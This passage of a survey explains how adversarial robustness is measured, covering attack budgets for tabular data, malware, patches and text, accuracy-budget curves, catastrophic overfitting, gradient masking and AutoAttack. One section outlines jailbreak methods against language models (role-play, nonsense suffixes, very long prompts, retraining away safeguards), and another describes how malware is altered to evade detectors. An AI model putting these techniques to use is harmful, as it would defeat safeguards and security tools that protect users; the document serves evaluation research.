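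*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) redefines imperceptibility to mean that an altered row fits the statistical patterns of the dataset, because otherwise a monitoring system could flag it as an anomaly. This approach can be combined with that of Kireev and colleagues, who allow the attacker's gain to be reduced by the expected loss from being caught. For instance, a 10% chance of losing $500 reduces his gain by $50. The attacker may then accept the risk of submitting an unusual row, which a rule of statistical consistency would forbid.

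Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, use a gradual limit. They compute a plausible distance for each dataset by adding 2 for every categorical column to the absolute medians of the numerical columns. Attacks within this distance count in full. Beyond it, their weight falls to 55% at 1.5 times the distance and 10% at twice the distance. Invalid entries, such as a row with two device types at once, can add a further penalty. The method stops absurd rows from dominating a robustness score, but it may discount an easy attack merely because the row is unusual, since the distance is based on typical values in the data rather than on what an attacker can do.

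A valid row must also obey rules that a distance limit does not capture. A person cannot change his date of birth, an age cannot be negative, and the total of a loan must match its instalments. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, found that 33 restricted which columns the attacker could change and 38 enforced valid types and ranges. Only 13 did both and also enforced relations between columns. CaFA, an attack that accounts for such relations, first computes a change with a version of PGD and then adjusts the row to satisfy rules extracted from the database, according to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025).

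### Malware that must still run

A malware detector usually converts a program into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. An attacker can compute which features to change but has to deliver a program, and there may be no working program with exactly those features. Lowd and Meek had already acknowledged that attackers can find it hard to work out the link between an object and its features.

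Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the list of features the feature space and the actual programs the problem space. They define a realistic attack by four requirements:

- The attacker has transformations that he can actually apply to the program, such as adding code.
- The program still does what it did before, including its harm.
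- The result looks plausible to someone who inspects it.
- The changes survive preprocessing, such as a tool that removes unused code.

Changing a program to alter one feature often alters others. Suppose an attacker wants a malicious app to call a function common in harmless apps. The attacker copies in working code that contains the call, but that code also adds permissions and other calls. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. Some may make the app look more suspicious, so the attacker has to judge each piece of code by its total effect on the detector's score.

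A limit on the number of changed features can therefore be both too loose and too strict. An attacker can easily add a large block of code that never runs, which may change hundreds of features, but he can't remove the single call that steals the data without defeating the purpose of the program. A robustness test that allows any 20 changes includes the removal and excludes the large addition. Biggio and colleagues respected part of this constraint in their PDF attack by only adding keywords. To count a success in the problem space, the evaluator has to produce the altered file and check that it still runs and does its harm.

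### Patches: area instead of amplitude

Someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign can make it as bright or dark as he likes, but he can cover only part of the sign. Silva and colleagues cite studies in which such stickers caused models to misidentify signs. The usual budget for a patch limits its area and leaves the values inside it free:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

Here p is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Multiplication is pixel by pixel. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 50 by 50 covers 2,500 of 50,176 pixels, or 5%. The L-infinity norm of the change can be as high as 1, about 64 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

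An L0 budget of 2,500 pixels would allow the same patch, but it would also let the attacker scatter those pixels over the whole picture, which is impossible with a sticker. The number of pixels a sticker covers also depends on the camera's position. At twice the distance, the same sticker covers about a quarter as many. A realistic budget would therefore specify the sticker's size relative to the sign and the distances and angles at which it has to work. Visibility matters less, because people may see the sticker without suspecting an attack.

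### Text: few edits can change the meaning

Researchers who attack text classifiers usually limit the number of characters or words that the attacker may change, and require the altered text to keep its original meaning. Limiting the number of changes does not ensure that the meaning stays the same. For example, changing one letter turns "The drug is now safe for children" into "The drug is not safe for children". As with the altered MNIST digits, a test that kept the old label would count the right answer as an error.

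Large edits can also leave the meaning intact. Lowd and Meek describe how spammers add whole paragraphs of unrelated text without changing the advertisement's offer. A paraphrase may replace nearly every word.

Restricting substitutions to synonyms helps, but a word's synonyms depend on its context. Dalvi and colleagues took synonyms from WordNet, a database of related words, without checking the surrounding sentence. A thesaurus may list both "inexpensive" and "shoddy" for "cheap", but only the first suits an advertisement for cheap flights. With 20 substitutions, small shifts in meaning can accumulate. So besides limiting the number of substitutions, the evaluator needs people to read the altered texts or some other check on meaning.

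### Prompts to language models

All the limits above start from an original input, such as a blank ballot or a malicious program. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output its safeguards should prevent, needs no original. Rando and colleagues argue that there is therefore no reason for a distance limit, which is meant to keep the correct answer the same. A model that must never give instructions for a bomb fails if any prompt gets it to do so.

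The attacker can therefore invent a role for the language model to play, append a string of nonsense or write an extremely long prompt. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. This would be a pointless test of an image classifier, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate. But an attacker who wants harmful information from a language model doesn't mind if its other abilities get worse.

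Without the limit, any prompt that leads to harmful text could count as an attack, even one that asks the model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt. Such a prompt gives the attacker nothing new. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no clear standard for which prompts count as valid attacks, which makes it hard to compare attacks or defences.

Rando and colleagues consider artificial limits, such as letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length or make a bounded number of changes to a sentence. With a prefix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prefixes. Nobody could try them all, but the worst case would be exactly defined, as it is for an L-infinity budget. A real attacker could still write a longer prefix. Rando and colleagues accept the counterargument that researchers avoided such limits because they wanted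 to study real attackers, but think well-defined problems are more productive when the aim is scientific understanding. They ask researchers to say whether their purpose is scientific understanding or practical security.

A limit on computation would also work without an original prompt. An evaluator could fix the number of queries or the total computation for each harmful request, and report how many requests succeed within that limit. This would make automated attacks comparable and show how quickly success rises with effort. It would be a weaker guide to security, because Rando and colleagues report that people still find better jailbreaks than automated searches do. A skilled person may need only a few queries, and anyone can copy a prompt that works. An evaluator who set the budget in money, as in the spam and fraud studies, would have to include the expert's time and allow for attackers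 who get the prompt for free.

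## What happens to a robustness score when the budget or the norm changes?

A robustness score holds for one value of the budget, whether the budget is stated in brightness levels, changed words or dollars. An accuracy-budget curve gives the score for every value. Göpfert (2019) proposed such curves in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* so that the analysis of a model would not depend on a single threshold.

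### Why the curve must fall

For a classifier f and a distance d, the height of the curve at budget ε is

the share of test inputs (x, y) for which f(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

When the perturbation budget ε is 0, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same, because every change allowed at ε = 4/255 is also allowed at ε = 8/255.

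Measured curves can break this rule because attacks sometimes miss adversarial examples that are within the budget. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran attacks with a fixed L1 budget, then also capped the change to any single pixel value. Against one ImageNet model, an attack succeeded on 63.50% of images without the cap and on 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some changes that work. An evaluator can repair a measured curve by counting any successful attack on an image as a success at every larger budget too.

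Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, measure the curve across budgets by finding the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds on each image. For multi-step attacks, they use binary search. FGSM takes a single full-length step, so it can fail at 8/255 on an image where it succeeds at 4/255, and binary search alone could miss the smallest successful ε. For FGSM, they therefore try a series of values in order before using binary search. They also plot a second curve, with the budget fixed and the attack given more iterations or queries.

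The idea comes from computer security. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) describes a "what-if analysis" in which the designer, before deploying a classifier, specifies a threat model, simulates the attack and measures how far performance drops. Biggio and Roli call the plot of performance against attack strength a security evaluation curve. Strength can mean the size of a perturbation or, for poisoning, the number of planted training examples. They warn that a designer who compares classifiers only without attacks may choose the one that fails sooner as attacks get stronger.

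### How two models change places

The choice of budget can change which model ranks as more robust. Suppose fooling model A takes a change of size 0.03 on each of four images, while fooling model B takes 0.01 on two of them and 0.08 on the other two. At a budget of 0.02, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. At 0.05, A drops to 0% and B stays at 50%.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such reversals among published CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives their robust accuracy under L-infinity budgets. Training on a "robust loss" uses a mathematical bound on the worst case instead of running an attack. Margin training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

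| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin and adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin training for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and narrowly last among the four protected networks at 8/255. All five networks are small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, so their scores are low by current standards. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two separate sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

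Biggio and Roli show why a defence can work at a small budget and fail at a larger one. They attacked the vision system of a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 objects, and tested a defence that rejects any picture whose internal representation lies far from those of the training examples. The defence somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures but helped against small changes. With larger changes, the altered picture's representation became indistinguishable from that of the object the attacker wanted the system to see, so the defence no longer rejected it.

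A curve can also show that training has fitted one budget too closely. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained with a budget of 0.1, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1. The training may have moved the decision boundary just past the budget, which would inflate a score measured at exactly that value. Of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at a single budget.

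### When training for a larger budget collapses

Scores listed at several budgets do not always form an accuracy-budget curve. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) compares ways of training CIFAR-10 networks, tests the networks with AutoAttack, and reports each score as an average over three runs.

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
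|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-FGSM (one step) | 43.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM (one step) | 44.43% | 30.32% | 19.06% | 6.78% |
| PGD (ten steps, 20 at 32/255) | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |

Each column comes from different networks, trained for the budget at which Lin tested them. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2024) also reports accuracy on unaltered images for the same experiments. For PGD training, it is 80.6%, 72.4%, 67.2% and 34.7% from left to right, whereas a single network would have the same accuracy in every column. So R-FGSM's 0.00% means that training for 12/255 failed. These results don't show how the R-FGSM networks trained for 8/255 would do at 12/255, and they could well score above zero.

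We can learn little about robustness from the last column, because a network that gave every CIFAR-10 picture the same label would score 10% under any attack. That is more than N-FGSM's 6.78% and close to PGD's 11.48%.

#### Catastrophic overfitting

R-FGSM's failure is known as catastrophic overfitting. Adversarial training with PGD is slow because it computes several gradients for each training image before every update. R-FGSM and N-FGSM instead add random noise to the image and take a single FGSM step. This cut the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data from 59.1 seconds to 11.0. R-FGSM draws its noise from ±ε and takes a step of 1.25ε, while N-FGSM draws from ±2ε and takes a step of ε.

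A single step finds a strong adversarial example only if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5, climbs to 3 a third of the way along the step and drops to 0.2 at the end. The single step lands where the loss is 0.2, so the network appears to handle this image well during training. PGD takes smaller steps and would find the peak. One-step training can therefore lower the loss at the end of the step by bending the loss surface, without making the network robust.

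When Lin and colleagues trained with R-FGSM at 16/255, accuracy against PGD fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 updates during the ninth pass through the data. Over the same updates, the number of training images whose loss the attack lowered rose from 0 to 70. They call these images abnormal adversarial examples and describe a vicious circle in which training on them further distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them.

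The experiments support part of this account. When Lin and colleagues left the abnormal examples out of training, the collapse still came, but later, so these examples speed it up but are not its only cause. Penalizing only the number of abnormal examples also failed to prevent the collapse. Adding a penalty on how strongly the network's outputs changed on these examples prevented it and raised accuracy against PGD at 16/255 from 0.00% to 23.87%. Abnormal examples also occur in multi-step training.

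The budget at which collapse occurs varies with the network and the length of training. R-FGSM scored 0.00% against PGD at 8/255 with a larger network, and again with the original network after 200 passes through the data instead of 30. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, Lin reports an average of 7.98% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 11.91, which suggests that some of the three runs collapsed and others did not. Taking two steps instead of one doesn't always prevent collapse. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, two-step PGD training scored 0.02% at 12/255.

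Ordinary test accuracy can conceal the problem. After 200 passes, the collapsed R-FGSM networks still classified 91.2% of unaltered images correctly. Training can also fail obviously, as it did on MNIST above a budget of 0.3 in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. At 0.4, Sharma and Chen's network scored 11.35% on both altered and unaltered digits. Exactly 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits are 1s, so the network had evidently learned to classify every image as a 1.

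### From one norm to another

Because of the inequality between the norms, robustness in one norm guarantees a little robustness in the other. On CIFAR-10, robustness to L-infinity changes of 8/255 guarantees robustness to L2 changes of only a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget, and robustness to L2 changes of 0.5 guarantees robustness to L-infinity changes of 2.3/255. Any robustness beyond these guarantees depends on the model.

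A simple MNIST classifier shows how much robustness can depend on the norm. Suppose it rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit, and that the original digits are purely black and white. No L-infinity change below 0.5 can affect it. But if an attacker flips six pixels from black to white, the change survives the rounding, and it has an L1 norm of 6 and an L2 norm of only 2.45.

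Sharma and Chen tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They used EAD, an extension of the Carlini–Wagner attack that adds an L1 penalty:

minimise c · M(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

M is the margin loss described earlier, and with β = 0 the formula is the Carlini–Wagner attack. The L1 penalty favours changing few pixels by a lot over changing many by a little. Sharma and Chen computed the changes on three undefended networks and transferred them to the defended one. The table gives untargeted results on 1,000 test digits, with the average size of the successful changes. A higher κ requires a more confident error.

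| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| PGD with ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

All these attacks exceed the stated budget of 0.3, so they do not refute the original claim. Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's changes distort the digits very little, but they base this on sample pictures. Mądry and colleagues had noted that L2 changes of 4.5 could confuse even a person, so the result at κ = 50 is weak evidence. The 39.9% result at κ = 10 is stronger evidence, because the changes are much smaller and the attacker never used the defended network to compute them. Square Attack's L2 version provides still clearer evidence, reducing networks trained in this way to 2.4% accuracy.

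Training for one norm can still help with another. Among the networks that Risse and colleagues compared, margin and adversarial training for L-infinity gave a better L2 curve than the same method for L2. The budgets explain much of this. The L2 network was trained for changes of length 0.1, while an L-infinity budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 length of up to 0.43, so the L-infinity network's training included much longer changes.

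For linear classifiers, the effect of changing the norm can be calculated exactly. An image's distance to the decision boundary is the gap between its score and the threshold, divided by a constant, and only the constant depends on the norm. Changing the norm therefore stretches the curve of accuracy against budget along the budget axis but keeps its shape. The constants differ between classifiers, so two classifiers' curves may cross under one norm and not under another.

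### Several norms at once

An attacker may not keep to one norm, so researchers have also tested models against a union of norms. The attacker may use any change that fits within at least one of several budgets, such as 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. An image counts as robust only if every attack under every norm fails.

A network's accuracy against the union of two attack types can't be calculated from its separate scores. Suppose a network classifies 85% of unaltered images correctly, 50% under L-infinity attacks and 60% under L2 attacks. The L-infinity attacks lower accuracy by 35 points and the L2 attacks by 25. If every image lost to the L2 attacks is also lost to the L-infinity attacks, accuracy against the union is 50%. If no image is lost to both, it is 25%. The average of the two scores is 55%, which is higher than accuracy against the union can be.

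To train a network for a union of norms, a program can run one attack per norm and then update the network on the most damaging result or on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) and Maini and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained for such unions. This training doesn't guarantee the best result under each norm. The last network in the table by Risse and colleagues was trained with a margin method designed to work for all the norms. The network trained only for L-infinity had better curves under both L-infinity and L2.

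Shirian and colleagues studied attacks whose changes must satisfy both an L1 budget and an L-infinity cap. On CIFAR-10 they set the L1 budget at 4, which lets an attacker change four input values from 0 to 1, or about 64 values by 16/255 each. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, adding a cap of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success rate. The attack had to search within both limits from the start. Running an L1 attack first and then clipping its changes to the cap gave success rates up to 88 percentage points lower.

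For ordinary networks, L1 and L-infinity attacks often exploit the same weakness. On one ImageNet model, an L1 attack succeeded on 89.0% of images with no cap on the change to each pixel value, and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. The capped changes all lie within the standard L-infinity budget for ImageNet, so a network truly robust at that budget would resist them all. Results for adversarially trained networks were more varied. L-infinity training may remove the weakness to changes spread over many pixels but not to concentrated ones, though the experiments do not establish this.

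### Changes that no norm describes well

Rotation, blur and snow, like a one-pixel shift, can change a picture by more than any usual budget allows and still leave it easy to recognise. Researchers therefore have to state the attacker's limit in other terms, such as rotation angle, blur radius or snow density. They can then plot accuracy against that limit, as they do against ε.

Some of these tests can come closer to an exact answer than a norm-limited test can. An evaluator who allows rotations of up to 30 degrees either way can try all 61 whole-degree angles. Snow and image warping have many more settings, so the evaluator again needs an attack that searches for the worst one.

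The ImageNet-UA benchmark (UA stands for unforeseen adversaries) tests classifiers on distortions that their designers did not train them to resist. Training at 8/255 never penalises a network for failing on a rotated or blurred picture, so any effect on such distortions is a by-product. The effect was harmful in tests by Galloway and colleagues but helpful in work that Croce and colleagues cite. Separate results for each distortion are therefore more informative than an average, which could hide a complete failure on rotation behind good scores on blur and snow.

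## Why do different attacks give different scores to the same model at the same budget?

The measured score depends on the attacks even when the model, norm and budget are fixed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019), with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255). The network's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images, 79.67% against the first attack, 47.99% against another and about 41% against the remaining two. The first attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 39% of the test images.

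### Steps, restarts and step size

An attack with few steps may miss an error that a longer run would find. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, which takes one step, and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Restarts can lower accuracy even more. In the L2 tests on MNIST described earlier, 100 restarts of PGD cut it almost in half.

Extra steps help only if they are a suitable size, because steps that are too large make the search jump back and forth over a peak in the loss. Croce and Hein ran a version of PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained networks, using seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations with all but the smallest steps, and those gave no better result in the end. The number of iterations alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. Ordinary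 PGD also keeps the same step size when the loss stalls.

### When the loss saturates

PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct label y. The model computes its probabilities from the logits z:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is then

(p_y − 1) × ∇z_y + the sum over all wrong labels i of pᵢ × ∇zᵢ

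Every term in the gradient has a factor that shrinks as the model grows more confident in the correct label. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct label a logit of 110 and every other label 0. Each wrong label then has a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Neural networks often run in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as 0 and the correct label's probability as exactly 1. Every factor is then 0, so the gradient is 0 for every pixel, even if small changes to the image would change the logits a lot.

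A tiny gradient weakens an L-infinity attack much less than a gradient of exactly 0 does. The attack uses only the sign of each component, so it moves a pixel with a gradient of 10⁻²⁰ as far as one with a gradient of 10. It doesn't move a pixel with a gradient of 0, because the sign of 0 is 0.

Dividing all ten logits by 10 reduces the lead from 110 to 11. Each wrong label now has a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the gradient is usable again. The model still gives every image the same label, so its adversarial examples are unchanged. Croce and Hein tried this on the level-set network. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and 100 iterations of PGD achieved very little. After they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

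The margin loss of the Carlini–Wagner attack avoids the problem in most cases because it compares logits directly. It still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, however, so an extreme scale could in principle disturb it too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that doesn't depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest logit of any wrong label) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

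where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For a picture of a cat with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 gives −2,000/4,000, which is also −0.5, and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when the label changes.

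The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity changes. The improved version of PGD described below reduced their average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The best ordinary version of PGD reduced it to 54.84% with cross-entropy.

### When the loss rises but the label stays the same

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can fail even if the gradient never vanishes. Gradient attacks cannot maximise classification error directly, so they maximise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that maximising a surrogate doesn't guarantee that classification error will increase.

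Suppose an attack on a cat picture can reach two altered images within the budget, and the model gives them these probabilities:

| Altered image | Cat | Dog | Ship | Cross-entropy loss | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Cat |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Dog |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can score an image the model still classifies correctly higher than an adversarial example, because the correctly classified image can have the higher loss. The margin, which is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label, would rank the adversarial example higher because it is positive only when the model is wrong.

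Checking the label after every step, as the version of PGD given earlier does, reduces the problem, since the search may pass through an adversarial example on its way to a higher loss. But it may never come near one. The problem also affects adversarial training, because a network that trains against weak attacks learns to resist only those. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* concludes that attacker and defender should optimise different quantities, and reports competitive results on CIFAR-10 for a training method based on this idea. The comparison of cross-entropy and DLR on the 43 networks doesn't separate misalignment from saturation, so either or both could explain the gap.

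### Gradient masking

Saturation is one cause of gradient masking, the lack of useful gradients that Square Attack can get around. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design necessarily causes, as opposed to masking that a network acquires in training, and they distinguish three forms of obfuscated gradients.

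**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the network sees it. A very small change almost always leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero. A slightly larger change moves the pixel to the next level and can still fool the network. Numerical problems such as saturation can also shatter gradients unintentionally.

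New defences can still make gradient attacks ineffective. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) adds a component that classifies an image by its distance to a typical example of each class, and builds some of those examples from the network's own first guesses. Gradient attacks on the complete system fail because these guesses switch abruptly from one label to another. Wang acknowledges that a naive test would give a false sense of security, and therefore also computes attacks on several substitute models, including the original classifier without the new component.

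**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices when they classify an image, such as resizing it by a random amount. The attacker computes a gradient for one random choice, but the defence makes a different one the next time, so a step based on that gradient may no longer help. Averaging the gradient over many random choices gives a better direction.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** often arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient of the whole loop is the product of one factor per round. Over 50 rounds, a factor of 0.1 per round gives 10⁻⁵⁰, which single precision stores as zero, while a factor of 10 gives 10⁵⁰, which is too large for single precision to hold.

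Masking often shows up as a weaker attack beating a stronger one. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget don't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
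- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

In each case, the evaluator knows that a better attack exists. For example, a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not reveal every case of masking.

### Counting image by image

Two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. Within the budget, attack A finds adversarial examples for images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B finds them for images 3, 4 and 5. The model scores 70% against each attack, so an evaluator who reports the lower of the two scores would report 70%. But five of the ten images have a known adversarial example, so robust accuracy is at most 50%.

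The correct rule is to count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly without an attack and after every attack in the suite. If correct(a, i) is 1 when the model gets image i right under attack a, and 0 otherwise, then

robust accuracy = the average over images i of { the minimum over attacks a of correct(a, i) }

where "no attack" is one of the options for a. Taking the average first and the minimum afterwards gives the misleading 70%.

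Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, uses the term "attack bundling" for choosing the most effective attack for each image, and gives an example in which 100 attacks each fool a model on a different one of 100 images. Each attack alone produces an error rate of 1%, but an attacker who can choose a different attack for each image raises it to 100%.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting by image, but note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. The rule also gives each defence a single score. Without it, researchers may report that one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y, which doesn't help anyone choose between them if Y is weak.

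Averaging over attacks is even worse, because adding a useless attack raises the score. In the example, a third attack that never succeeds would raise the average from 70% to 80%. Croce and colleagues recount that Carlini criticised DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark of attacks and defences, for reporting such averages.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the choices that lead to weak tests. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

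1. APGD (Auto-PGD) with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 iterations on each of nine wrong labels.
3. A targeted version of the FAB attack, also for 100 iterations on each of nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, which gives the image-by-image result and saves time. Evaluators don't have to choose any settings, and Croce and Hein used the same settings for all datasets and norms.

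#### How APGD sets its step size

APGD is PGD with a step size that depends on its progress. The first steps have size 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, so that the attack explores before it refines. At fixed points in the run, the program decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 iterations, it does so after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

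- Fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not change then.

After each halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8/255, steps begin at 16/255 and reach 1/255 after four halvings. Each update also carries over part of the previous move, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too sharply.

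Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at three step sizes. APGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, and on 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the networks where APGD did worse had gradient masking, and the largest fixed step worked best on them.

#### Why the second and third attacks have targets

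A targeted attack can give a lower robust accuracy than an untargeted one, even though the evaluator counts any wrong label as a success. Trying the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn makes the search more varied than maximizing a single loss. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD with DLR gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. Targeting also makes FAB practical on ImageNet, because the untargeted version needs a gradient for each of the 1,000 labels at every step.

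For a target label t, the loss is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator differs from the untargeted one because, with the original, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the target was the third-highest label, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did.

### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. Of 49 models without random components, 48 scored lower than their designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They also tested defences with random components, averaging each gradient over 20 computations. All nine results were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

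The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, which scored 52.84% under AutoAttack, compared with a reported 52.81%. Its designers had tested it using a PGD variant with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or 36,000 iterations per image. AutoAttack uses at most 1,900 iterations per image across its three gradient attacks, plus 5,000 queries for Square Attack.

The table gives results for five of the CIFAR-10 networks. The budget is 8/255 for the first, third and fourth, and 0.031 for the other two.

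| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 45.8% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
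| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one of these networks, and the fourth, APGD with DLR, is well behind Square Attack on the last. Across all the models, the accuracy measured with cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points higher than with the best attack. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for DLR APGD. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack, which is black-box, beat all three white-box attacks, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. FAB caused no new errors on that network and left its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. Counting image by image lowered the best single result by only 0.2 to 2 points, so it mattered much less here than the choice of attacks.

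The accuracy under attack of the network of Mądry and colleagues fell only slightly, from 45.8% to 44.04%. The two figures may not come from the same weights, because accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3% in the original paper and 87.14% in the re-test. Croce and Hein list the reported figure as 47.04%, but the drop is at most three points from either figure, and the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point. One would expect this of a network with useful gradients, and Athalye and colleagues had already concluded that this kind of adversarial training doesn't obfuscate gradients.

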